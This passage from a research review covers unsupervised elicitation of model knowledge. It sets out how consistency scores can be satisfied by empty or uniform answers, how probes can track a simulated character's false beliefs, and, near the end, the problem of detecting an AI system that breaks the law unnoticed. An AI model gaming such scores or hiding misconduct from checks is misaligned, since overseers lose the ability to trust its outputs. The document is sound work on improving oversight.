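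Wen and colleagues then used the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies without human help, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't directly measure how often the assistant was right.

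The method fails when the model doesn't already associate the concept with the task. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair. The model had only the instruction to pick the better poem, and it did no better than guessing, because agreement among its labels could not reveal the researchers' criterion.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work when they do. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours across contexts. Many rules can fit a small set of gold labels. Choosing the most coherent one is like choosing the simplest, with simplicity judged by what the model learned in its original training. The theory still includes gold labels because it treats the complete training process as semi-supervised. It also favours the original model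 because that model approximates the data well, but this does not protect against errors that are common in the data.

### Why a consistency score can reward empty answers

A model can reduce its contradictions by claiming less. Suppose two related answers conflict 20% of the time when the model gives both. If it replies "unknown" to a random half of all questions, it gives both answers only a quarter of the time, and the rate of conflict across all pairs falls to 5% even though the model hasn't learned anything.

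A model can also score well by giving the same answer every time. If it answers "yes" to every question, it passes every paraphrase test, and if every label is "true", each one is easy to predict from the others. C3 compares two distributions of answers, so a model that guesses also gets a perfect score if it guesses in the same proportions with and without the added sentence.

| What the score rewards | An empty way to get it | A guard | What can still pass |
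|---|---|---|---|
| Few contradictions | "Unknown" every time | Count the unanswered questions | A consistent false story |
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | 50% for both | Reward confidence | Any property that splits the questions in two |
| Predictable labels | The same label everywhere | Forbid conflicting labels | A different concept from the intended one |
| The same answers in every context | One fixed answer, or steady guessing | Check some answers against gold labels | Stable errors outside the sample |

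In Wen and colleagues' method, the guard for Alpaca was a rule that A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without it, the search almost always gave everything the same label. On TruthfulQA, removing the guard made results only moderately worse.

The TruthfulQA rule was that two different answers to a question can't both be true. This forbids labelling everything "true" but allows labelling everything "false", so something else must also have prevented uniform labels. The researchers credit most of their success to mutual predictability and say the rules mainly made uniform labels less likely.

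### What evidence from outside can add

A few gold labels can show which direction of a consistent set of answers is correct. If a probe is 70% accurate in one direction and 30% accurate in the other, 15 randomly chosen labelled questions will identify the more accurate direction about 95% of the time. For an ordering of 20 events, one known comparison between two events is enough to rule out either that order or its exact reverse. Determining the whole order from outside facts alone would take at least 62 yes-or-no facts, because each fact can at best halve the number of possible orders.

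Labels help most when they cover cases where the truth differs from what a probe is likely to have learned instead. Suppose a probe has learned Alice's opinions, and Alice is right 90% of the time. The probe would look 90% accurate, and a sample of 50 labels would include only about five cases that could reveal this, the ones she gets wrong.

We can also test a method on consistency rules that were left out of its training. The probe that separated "Banana" from "Shed" satisfied the rule about negation, but its answer to a question would change if we swapped one word for the other. It would also accept some claims while rejecting what follows from them. Methods that improve consistency are worth testing this way too, since Paleka and colleagues' corrected forecasts didn't reliably improve on rules that the correction didn't use.

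Further logical tests can't catch every error, because if Alice has a coherent set of false beliefs, a probe that tracks them will satisfy every constraint. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels from easier questions can help. They compared CCS, related probes, a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute, and probes trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. All the tests used Llama 3.1 models.

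Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, almost every method's answers followed the speaker's political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true.

The mix of training examples also mattered. The researchers tested whether the methods could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one, so labels from an easy task helped in one case but not reliably.

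The methods' scores were also too confident on questions with no right answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, the methods scored the political statements about as decisively as the mathematics. Combining several probes, or combining CCS with the easy labels, reduced some of these problems but didn't reliably solve any.

Another model can serve as an outside reference when verified answers are scarce. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, compare a small model's choice of words with that of a larger "expert" model. They then train a classifier to predict whether whole responses are right, which requires labelled examples. They don't treat the expert as an authority on the truth. The stable errors on statistics questions suggest that models may share misconceptions, and comparing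 two models won't expose a misconception they share.

Checking answers against facts about the world is a better way to find shared errors, but a model can learn the facts and still give contradictory answers, as Llama-3-8B did after Lin and colleagues trained it on the cities' positions. Accuracy and consistency therefore need separate tests.

The hardest cases have no labels, such as detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail in such cases without anyone knowing until it caused serious harm. They recommend first testing methods on tasks that have known answers but include the same difficulties, such as rare violations and misleading features that are more prominent than the truth.
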